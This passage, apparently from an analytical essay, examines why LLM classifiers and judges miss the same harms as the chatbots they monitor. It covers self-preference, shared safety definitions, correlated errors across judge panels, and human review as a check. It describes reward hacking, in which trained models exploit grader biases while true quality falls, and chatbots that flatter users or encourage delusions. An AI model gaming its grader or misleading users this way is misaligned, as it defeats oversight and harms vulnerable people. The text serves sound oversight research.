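Language models used as judges favour models that resemble them, as well as their own outputs. Panickssery and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both reported the preference for their own outputs in 2024, and the makers of some public rankings tried to avoid it by leaving the judge out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is not enough. Nine models judged free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions, and all nine gave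 higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes were similar to their own. The link weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

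Neither study could trace the shared mistakes to particular training data, which companies seldom disclose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes one likely way models come to share mistakes. The published training code for Perplexity's Decider, a model that grades text, uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples, so the Decider could inherit the OpenAI model's mistakes.

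### A shared view of what is acceptable

Safety training teaches models which content to treat as harmful. If a chatbot and its classifier learned the same boundary, the chatbot will give replies that fall on the acceptable side of it, and the classifier will pass them. In principle, the definition in the classifier's prompt should override the learned boundary.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this on 13 models, mostly by asking them whether users' requests were safe. Leaving the definition out of the prompt barely changed the models' accuracy. The researchers then altered the definition. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of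 the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%.

When Alloula and colleagues kept the rules the same but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the rules. A company could run the same comparison on its own definitions in an afternoon.

The altered definitions were deliberately odd, and judges may be more likely to apply a sensible refinement. But if clinicians persuade a company to add sympathetic agreement with a delusion to its definition of harm, the classifier may still apply the boundary it learned in training, which the chatbot also follows. Switching to another company's model might not help, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard list of 13 hazard categories, and their safety policies have much in common.

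### Training the chatbot on the measuring instrument

A company can also create a shared blind spot by training the chatbot on its own grader's scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of the reply's true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by making replies better or by making them fit the grader's biases. Researchers call the second *reward hacking*.

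Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on scores from GPT-4o-mini, which checked each reply against a rubric, or list of criteria. Every 20 steps they tested the model on a separate set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used in the training, both graded the answers. The scores from both graders rose until about step 240, when the scores from Claude peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while those from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

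Claude's scores are also imperfect, but a constant bias in either grader couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. A company that tracked only the training grader's scores would have reported progress throughout. To reduce the problem, the researchers randomly left out some of the criteria at each step. This raised Claude's average score late in training by up to two points for the medical model and seven for a similar model trained on science questions, but the scores still declined from their peaks.

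Checking the grader before training gives only limited protection. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria when it graded the model's replies before training. As training progressed, the share of newly earned credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

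The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made nearly the same kinds. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, when they had to infer something the reply never stated, or when the reply was merely on the right topic. In a mental-health rubric, a reply that mentions a crisis line in passing could similarly earn credit for "assesses the risk and offers support".

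Even the stronger grader did not ensure better replies. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gains were mostly in completeness and that accuracy, relevance and conciseness declined.

These experiments put far more pressure on the grader than a company does by merely writing its training examples and its classifier's prompt from the same guide. OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train and track its models, but it has not said whether it also uses the same grader for both. If so, this effect could have inflated its reported reductions of 65–80%. An obvious precaution is to keep at least one grader, and preferably one set of definitions, out of training.

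### How far these results apply to harm

Exam questions have answer keys, and most studies of shared mistakes compare two models doing the same task, whereas a chatbot and its classifier do different tasks. The leaderboard percentages also have no direct counterpart in harm classification, because two models that both wrongly answer "no harm" always agree. The relevant measure there is how often both are wrong.

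In the part of their study closest to judging harm, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That is high, but it probably overstates the shared error, because if the person who rated a résumé was too harsh, every model looks too generous by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that random error in the reference ratings looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

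Rao and Callison-Burch provide newer evidence, some of it from chatbot replies about health, that LLM judges share errors even with models of a different design. They compared the judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They gave three LLM judges the 84 items (from essays, dialogues and assistant replies) on which a decision model called Jev had made its most confident errors. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLM judges repeated nearly as many errors.

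Many of these "errors" are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with one another, so the models may often have shared a reasonable minority opinion. The result on health conversations is smaller but more relevant, because the judges had to say whether a reply met a criterion. When the Decider was confidently wrong, the LLM judges were wrong 44.4% of the time, compared with an expected 24.8%. If a classifier's miss rate rose that much on a chatbot's own failures, a company that corrected its count with the average miss rate would still understate the harm by about a quarter.

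The size of the problem probably depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A helpful, fluent chatbot is also more likely to produce bad advice than explicit harm. A low measured rate of violent replies is therefore more credible than a low measured rate of harmful advice.

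### Why agreement between models cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three judges each give a reply 8 out of 10. The reply may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three judges may overrate it by 5. The scores are the same either way, and adding a fourth judge who shares that error would only produce another 8. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds generally. Adding any amount to a reply's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, so one can't determine the size of the shared error from the scores alone.

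Disagreement between judges measures only the errors that they don't share. If each judge's error consists of a shared part c and an individual part u, the variance of the average error across J judges is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding more judges reduces the effect of their independent errors but not of the errors they share. Judges that mostly agree may therefore be right or may be making the same mistakes, and only outside evidence, such as human labels, can show which.

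Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true and false claims, using both the models' answers and their *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims, used the activations to predict whether each claim was true. Pairs of models both answered that a claim was true for 13.3% of the false claims, while pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were individually more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

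The researchers then trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both probes accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets, and in some tests it did worse than chance. Afrin and Shihab's result still applies, because the probes learned from labelled claims, and those labels are the outside evidence. To build such a detector, a company would need labelled examples of harm from its own chatbot. The poor results on new datasets suggest that it would also need new labels when the harms changed.

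Logic can expose some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they share an error. In some of the tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove up to 11% false. A company could ask its classifier whether a reply encouraged a delusion and, separately, whether it avoided doing so. But a classifier that fails to recognise the encouragement would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so the check would not detect its error.

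### Whether harm is easier to recognise than to avoid

Companies can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the classifier has an easier task than the chatbot. The chatbot has to compose an answer in the middle of a conversation, perhaps after hours of pressure from an insistent user. The classifier reads the finished transcript, including the user's reactions, and uses a rubric to answer one narrow question. Even if both are the same model, the classifier might easily recognise a mistake that it would have made as the chatbot.

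When a model that usually behaves well gives way to pressure or loses track of an earlier warning, a fresh copy of it used as the classifier has a fair chance of noticing, because the copy is not under the same pressure. The copy is much less likely to notice a harmful reply if the model never learned that replies of that kind are harmful. The transcript does not supply the missing knowledge, and a rubric supplies it only if the copy applies the rubric.

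There is some direct evidence that models can recognise bad replies. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, wrote 16 messages based on published descriptions of patients with psychosis and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people rated all 64 replies on seven criteria and settled their disagreements, and three models from other developers then rated the same replies on the same criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the people's final ratings was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was not far below the 0.80 between the two people.

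Gemini agreed perfectly with the human raters on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help. But agreement between the raters and a majority vote of the three models was only 0.34 on whether a reply had embellished the user's delusion, as when Llama advised someone who saw hostile green shadows to create a protective barrier. The models did best on the first criterion, a simple omission, and worst on the second, which comes closest to describing how a chatbot might make psychosis worse. The sample is small, and the raters had no clinical training. The study also can't show whether a model recognises its own mistakes, because Reese and colleagues chose not to have any model judge its own replies.

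Other results weaken the companies' reply. ASTRA, the monitor for mental-health chatbots, had a written description of each risk and still missed 26% of the conversations in which a chatbot responded badly to talk of self-harm. The graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments had a rubric for every question. In Alloula and colleagues' study, new definitions had little effect on the judges' verdicts.

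A fairly small experiment could settle whether a classifier misses more of a given chatbot's harmful replies than of those from other sources. Clinicians would read a random sample of the chatbot's replies to distressed users, without seeing any labels, and pick out the harmful ones. The company would then run its classifier on these and on harmful replies of similar severity from other sources. If the classifier caught about the same share of both, that would suggest it has no particular blind spot for the chatbot's errors. If it caught 85% of the others and 65% of the chatbot's own, that would suggest it does. About 75 harmful replies in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but finding 75 in the chatbot's real traffic would be expensive.

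None of the studies here ran this test. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's outputs than when models judge fixed claims, as in their study, and that nobody has yet tested this in their framework. The companies' reply is therefore plausible but untested, and I would not be surprised if it held for crisis lines but not for flattery.

### Using another company's model as the judge

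Anthropic has used Claude models to label conversations with Claude, and switching to a competitor's model would seem to be a simple fix. It should reduce self-preference and remove whatever errors are peculiar to one developer. (A company that doesn't want to send users' conversations to a competitor can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.)

Using a judge from a different model family seems to add little independence. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, the correlation between their probes' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from how often each model was wrong, so switching to a more independent but less accurate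 judge can easily leave the total number of shared errors unchanged.

Adding more judges has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

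9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Errors were only slightly more alike in pairs from the same model family than in other pairs, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of this similarity arises because some sentences are hard for anyone, but Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent.

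A majority vote among several judge models can also overrule the only one that is right. If only one model in five detects a certain kind of harmful reply, its flags will always be outvoted. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a model for judging the psychological safety of chatbots, reports that judges' disagreements about clinical safety are systematic rather than random, and advises against averaging when one judge is an outlier on the most serious cases.

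Disagreements between models from different companies are still useful because at least one model must be wrong, and people could read those cases first. But as *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) acknowledges about its own labels, experts who concentrate on disagreements can miss errors that all the judges share. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a panel's riskier approvals of factual claims against outside sources. No such source can show whether a reply harmed someone, so the equivalent for harm is to have people read some of the conversations that every model passed.

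How much a second judge adds depends on whether the blind spot is specific to one company's models or shared across the industry. In the worked example, the retrained chatbot still gives 400 replies that encourage withdrawal, and the classifier misses 320 of them. A competitor's model without the blind spot might catch 95% of those 320, or 304, and the company would learn of the problem at once. A model that also caught only 20% of such replies, but whose misses were independent of the first classifier's, would find 64. A model that missed exactly the same replies would find none, and classifiers from two developers would both label the 320 harmful replies as harmless.

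## Human judgement as the standard of comparison

When several classifiers miss the same harms, the obvious remedy is to have people read some of the conversations. Companies can object that people would do no better, and that comparing a classifier with unreliable readers proves little.

### The case against human readers

People who read transcripts all day get tired and start to skim. They disagree about borderline messages such as "I just want it all to stop", and they see too few real cases to keep a steady standard. If one conversation in 2,000 involves psychosis, someone who reads 100 a day will see one about once a month. An LLM classifier gets the same instructions for every conversation.

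Models may also detect things that people overlook. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges used to find problems in its models' behaviour across millions of conversations in several languages. Some of the problems the judges identified appeared to be imperceptible to users. Such a problem could be real or a false alarm, however, and the judge's output alone can't show which.

Then there is the effect on the readers. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) counts sparing reviewers some of this psychological harm among the benefits of using LLMs. (The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what to remove from its platforms.)

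Most of this is true, but the claim that models apply one definition evenly is doubtful. The judge that audited Ash flagged 231 conversations in only one of four identical runs, and the output of the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested barely changed when the definition did. A model given the same instructions every time may still apply them unevenly.

### What reading chats involves at OpenAI

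The Pulitzer Center describes a reviewer called Sarah who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI says another small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban their accounts.

A much larger group reads ChatGPT conversations for a different purpose. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies to real users, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users know about this.

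Those users have reason to object. But a company that already pays hundreds of people to read conversations to improve its product can't reasonably refuse on privacy grounds to have a few of them check its safety statistics.

The distress argument is also weaker for a random sample than for a queue of flagged conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 involves suicidal planning, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two. Reading the whole sample at two minutes per conversation would take 67 hours, most of it spent on recipes, homework and computer code. However, the sample would contain too few cases of suicidal planning to measure sensitivity well.

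OpenAI's long-term plans could rule out even this check. In a post about its legal dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI says it is developing client-side encryption, which would make messages unreadable to the company. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach a small team of people. Those people could find false alarms among the most serious flags, but they would never see a conversation that the system had missed. Users could fill part of the gap by volunteering their conversations, although volunteers may not be typical.

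### How far OpenAI's clinicians agreed

The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. That sounds respectable, but two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Reese and colleagues used in their study of replies to psychosis, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

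Chance agreement depends on how often the raters use each category. If two clinicians each rate 80% of replies acceptable at random, they will both say "acceptable" 64% of the time and both say "unacceptable" 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of replies. OpenAI published the percentage agreement but not kappa. If the clinicians chose between two categories, the possibilities include these:

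| Split of ratings | Chance agreement | Kappa if observed agreement is 71% | Kappa if observed agreement is 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

In the lower row, when one clinician called a reply unacceptable, a second would have agreed only 28–43% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This much disagreement limits what a comparison between a classifier and a single clinician can show. Suppose that each reply has a correct rating, that these ratings split evenly between two options, and that clinicians err independently and equally often in both directions. If each clinician is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 71–77% then implies that a is between 82% and 87%, so a perfect classifier would match a given clinician on only 82–87% of replies. If a company reported 95% agreement, its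 classifier would most likely have learned that clinician's mistakes.

Random errors by the raters would also make OpenAI's improvements look smaller than they were. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 40% to 10%, raters who were right 85% of the time would report a fall from 43% to 22%. They would therefore report a 49% reduction when the real one was 75%.

Using several raters helps, since a majority of three clinicians who are each right 85% of the time would be right about 94% of the time, again if their errors were independent. Narrower questions probably help too. Reese and colleagues' two raters, who had no clinical training, reached a kappa of 0.80 on specific criteria. The figure of 71–77% therefore reflects the difficulty of OpenAI's question as much as the skill of clinicians.

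### Rare harms and 7,531 Instagram messages

When a harm is rare, human labels, like a classifier's, can contain more false positives than true ones. Suppose that 700 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a reader recognises 90% of them but wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones. The reader will mark 630 harmful conversations and 9,993 harmless ones. A company that treated these labels as the truth would conclude that even a perfect classifier caught only 6% of harmful conversations, because the classifier would correctly leave the 9,993 unmarked.

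The fix is to have a second person read every conversation the first one marked. If the second reader had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 567 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones would remain. The total would be about 667, close to the true 700, though real readers would probably share some mistakes.

Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Detecting and Responding to Online Harassment with Large Language Models*, used a similar procedure on private Instagram messages that 26 people aged 12 to 18 had donated. Seven people labelled messages as harassment or not. One of the researchers then labelled the messages again without seeing the first labels, and another researcher settled the disagreements. Of 7,531 messages that the young people had received, 41 counted as harassment.

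The classifier was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which read each message together with the 50 before it and then rechecked its flags in a second step. The researchers excluded three messages used as examples in the prompts. The model caught 26 of the 40 remaining cases of harassment and wrongly flagged 158 other messages. In total, it flagged 2.4% of the messages, while people had found harassment in 0.5%.

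Llama's labels matched the human ones on 97.7% of messages. Kappa works out at only 0.23, because nearly all of that agreement was about harmless messages. Llama would probably do somewhat worse on new messages, since Lu and colleagues revised the prompts dozens of times while checking the results against these same human labels.

The human labels also have weaknesses. One person who worked on the study said that some of the harassment was minor, and anything missed in both rounds of labelling would have gone uncorrected. If, hypothetically, 20 of the model's 158 "false alarms" were real harassment that people had overlooked, the true rate of harassment would be 0.8% instead of 0.5%, and the model's sensitivity would be 77% instead of 65%. Rereading the 158 messages could show how many were real harassment.

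### Meta's comparison of AI with human moderators

Meta has made the strongest public claim that models now outperform people at this kind of work. In March 2026, it announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year.

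Meta says that in internal tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*). Like OpenAI's 65%, the 13% is reported without the underlying rates, and Meta's sample size is also missing. A rough baseline is Meta's earlier statement, quoted by Social Media Today, that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025.

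To count mistakes, Meta needs a way to decide which decisions were right. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. If the 13% figure comes from the same kind of test, it shows that AI agrees with expert reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. That could well be true, and it would be a good reason to automate routine decisions. But Meta would have needed its experts to measure the improvement, so the result doesn't support removing human checks.

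Several employees gave The Guardian a much less flattering account in November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts they should leave up. Users also find it harder to get these mistakes fixed, because some teams have lost half or more of their staff. The employees offer no error rates, and they had just watched colleagues lose their jobs. Readers also can't tell from their account which problems come from the AI and which come from the layoffs.

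Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose 80% of decisions concern English posts and people err on 10% of decisions in every language. If AI errs on 7% of the English posts and 15.5% of the others, its overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than people's, but its error rate in other languages is 55% higher than theirs.

The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions a system makes. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) reports one employee's point that automated systems work faster than people and can therefore make more mistakes. A system that made 13% fewer mistakes per decision than people but twice as many decisions would make 74% more mistakes in total.

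### Dialects and smaller languages

Classifiers can learn from people to treat some groups' ordinary speech as abuse. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in those datasets had a similar bias. When the researchers told annotators what dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer African American English tweets offensive. The biased classifiers would have looked accurate when compared with the original labels.

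Those were small models trained for a single task, and today's LLMs cover far more languages and dialects. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages, and that the new systems can adapt to regional code words and slang. But a system can cover a language and still make many more mistakes in it than in others. The Oversight Board hopes that LLMs will improve moderation in "low-resource" languages, which have little text for models to learn from, but warns that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In October 2026 it asked the public for research on those languages and for ways to test and audit the systems. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so its report may contain better evidence than either Meta or its employees have given.

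A company that publishes rates of harm can report a difference between groups that does not exist if its classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose that 0.07% of users in each of two groups are in crisis, and that the classifier catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users in one group and 0.2% in the other, the company will report rates of 0.16% and 0.26%. Reviewers unfamiliar with the second group's dialect might confirm many of the false alarms. A useful check would need people who speak the dialect to read a sample of that group's conversations.

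### Agreement as the main test of a classifier

Human raters may agree with each other and still be measuring the wrong thing. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies of LLM judges mostly tested *convergent validity*, which is how closely a measurement matches another measurement of the same construct. A match is informative only if the other measurement is sound, and they argue that human ratings of generated text often aren't.

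One example is a popular set of news summaries that people had rated for fluency from 1 to 5. Three papers used it to test LLM judges. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the third confused fluent writing with "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The papers also used different scales. Even if the judges' scores correlated highly with the human ratings, it would be unclear what either had measured.

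Social scientists have adopted LLM classifiers with similarly uneven checks. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers in eight leading journals and found 27 that used LLMs to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. Six of these papers reported no validation for a total of 8 tasks, 5 of which were used in a paper's main analysis. For 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers described the concept in only a word or a short phrase, as in one prompt that asked only whether a post was offensive.

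Most of the others compared the LLM's labels with a gold standard, often using percentage agreement without correcting for chance. Some used samples far too small to test a rare category, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. Desai and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. One is *predictive validity*, the degree to which a measurement predicts what it should. For example, a company could test whether users its classifier flags for emotional dependence later report being dependent.

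These criticisms count against treating human labels as the truth, but they don't justify using no labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined KR-20, a statistic that needs no labels and so can look like an alternative to them. Psychologists use it to see whether the items on a test tend to go together. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers, each against a checklist of ten points. Zhu constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks.

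The KR-20 coefficient of 0.52 does not measure Claude's reliability, because a marker that never made a mistake would have scored almost the same. Claude gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing, and KR-20 did not reflect these errors. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 while Claude's overall error rate stayed fixed. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself requires either gold labels or a test with varied prompts. Varying the prompt shows only whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording.

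Kappa needs a second rater, and its value depends partly on the test set, as the two rows of possible values for OpenAI's clinicians show. A company comparing its classifier's kappa with that of human raters should therefore calculate both on the same conversations.

### People as a second instrument

If a company treats its human readers' labels as the truth, it will count each of their mistakes as the classifier's, or fail to notice the mistake if the classifier made it too. It can instead treat the readers as a second imperfect instrument that tends to fail on different conversations. The readers then don't have to be better than the classifier, as long as they catch some of what it misses.

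Suppose that readers and a classifier independently label the same 10,000 random conversations, and a small panel then discusses everything either flagged and discards the false alarms. Of the harmful conversations that remain, the readers found 60 and the classifier found 50, with 30 found by both. Comparison with the readers' labels shows that the classifier missed at least 30 harmful conversations, but the readers also missed at least 20.

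The overlap also gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals that they can't all catch:

total cases = (readers' cases × classifier's cases) / cases on both lists = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The readers found 30 of the classifier's 50 cases, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all cases, there were 100 in total, and the classifier caught half. This estimate doesn't assume that the readers were right about all 10,000 conversations, but it does require the panel to be right about the flagged ones. Several people discussing a short list are much less likely to err than one person reading thousands of transcripts alone.

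The calculation assumes that the two instruments miss cases independently. They probably don't, because subtle cases are harder than blatant ones for both to detect. Rao and Callison-Burch found that most of one model's confident errors were on items that people also disagreed about. Such *correlated error* makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the 100 would be closer to a minimum. The estimate also leaves out harm that left no trace in the transcripts, but it is still better than the 50 the classifier found by itself.

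Human inconsistency is less of a problem here than the objection suggests. A tired reader might miss one conversation but notice a similar one the next morning, and a second reader may catch what the first missed. A classifier that doesn't recognise a certain kind of encouragement may miss it every time it occurs, and rerunning the classifier won't help much.

To keep the readers' errors different from the classifier's, the company should not show the readers the classifier's labels, because people tend to go along with a suggestion. It also should not tune the classifier on the labels later used to check it, as Lu and colleagues did, since the classifier may learn the readers' mistakes.

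Reasonable clinicians will sometimes disagree about whether a reply was harmful, however long they discuss it. A classifier does not resolve these disagreements by giving the same answer every time. The company could publish two rates, one for replies that every member of the panel considers harmful and one for replies that at least one member does. If the rates were 0.05% and 0.15%, readers would know that the panel disagreed about two-thirds of the replies that any member considered harmful.

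## A case examined: Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might give users a false picture of reality, take over their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. They call this *disempowerment potential*. Outsiders can examine this study much more closely than OpenAI's prevalence figures because its appendices contain the full prompts, the validation results and enough counts to test all four premises of the argument behind a headline rate.

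### How the study produced its figures

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those that looked like routine technical work, factual questions or deliberate misuse. Instructed to keep anything doubtful, it kept 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales cover the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four cover conditions that may make such distortion more likely, such as attachment to Claude or a personal crisis.

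On the scale for beliefs, *reality distortion potential*, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. After a moderate or severe rating, Opus also judged whether the distortion was "actualised", meaning that the transcript contained explicit signs that the user had come to believe something false. For actions, the main sign was that the user regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. Opus made these judgements, and no person read the measured conversations.

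| Reality distortion | Conversations | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 1,499,397 | 100% |
| Passed the screen | 110,233 | 7.35% |
| Moderate or severe potential | about 7,200 | 0.48% |
| Severe potential | about 1,140 | 0.076% |
| Actualised | about 720 | 0.048% |

Opus found actualised action distortion in 0.018% of conversations and no actualised distortion of value judgements. It rated users as severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300. Milder ratings were far more common. Briefly's *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* gives the rate of at least mild potential as one in 50 to one in 70 conversations, depending on the type.

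### One person's reading of 50 conversations

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The conversations came from a separate set of chats that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers used only English conversations and selected them by the severity that earlier classifiers had predicted, including extra conversations predicted to be severe. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74.3% of the time and was within one level 96.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rating slightly more often (75.7%) but was within one level less often (90.3%). The researchers chose Opus because it was within one level more often.

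The paper's main text gives only the rate of agreement within one level, 96.3%, and leaves exact agreement to an appendix. If the true ratings were spread evenly over the four levels, random guesses would be within one level 62.5% of the time, so 96.3% does show that Opus was following the scales. But the headline figure counts only the top level, so errors of one level can change it greatly. Suppose 550 of the 7,200 conversations are truly severe and 6,650 are moderate. If Opus put a tenth of each group in the other, it would report 495 + 665 = 1,160 severe conversations, which is more than double the true number and close to what the study found. Yet every rating would be within one level of the truth. Readers would need to know how many of Opus's severe ratings the person agreed with, and the paper doesn't report this.

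The sample also can't provide a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic. Even if Opus had raised no false alarms in 50 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 7%, about a hundred times the share of conversations it rated severe. Selecting conversations by predicted severity is a sensible way to find rare cases, and researchers can correct for it by weighting each group by its share of the traffic. But this sample wasn't drawn from the traffic being measured, and it included too few apparently harmless conversations for that correction to work.

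*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a less selective sample to check its classifier. Researchers hand-labelled about 50 randomly chosen conversations from each country, 194 in total. The classifier caught 78% of the conversations in which users were mainly expressing themselves, rather than asking for information or for work, but only 35% of its labels for that category were correct. Counting the labels would have overstated the category's frequency in that sample by a factor of 2.2. The sample was large enough to reveal this error because the category was common, but it would be too small to do the same for severe reality distortion, which is rarer.

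### A screen tested against another model

Sharma and colleagues tested the Haiku screen by running both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 user-rated conversations. They found that Haiku discarded 12.1% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. They describe this as retaining almost 90%.

This comparison used no human labels. If Haiku discarded a harmful conversation and Opus also rated it harmless, the test counted the result as correct. The 12.1% therefore measures how often the small model disagreed with the large one, and the share of truly harmful conversations that the screen discards may be higher. That share may also differ in ordinary traffic, since Haiku passed 21.6% of the rated conversations but only 7.35% in the main study.

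The screen should reduce false alarms, because two models have to make a mistake before a harmless conversation enters the count. Sharma and colleagues suggest this, but they did not measure the effect.

### Could false alarms account for the counts?

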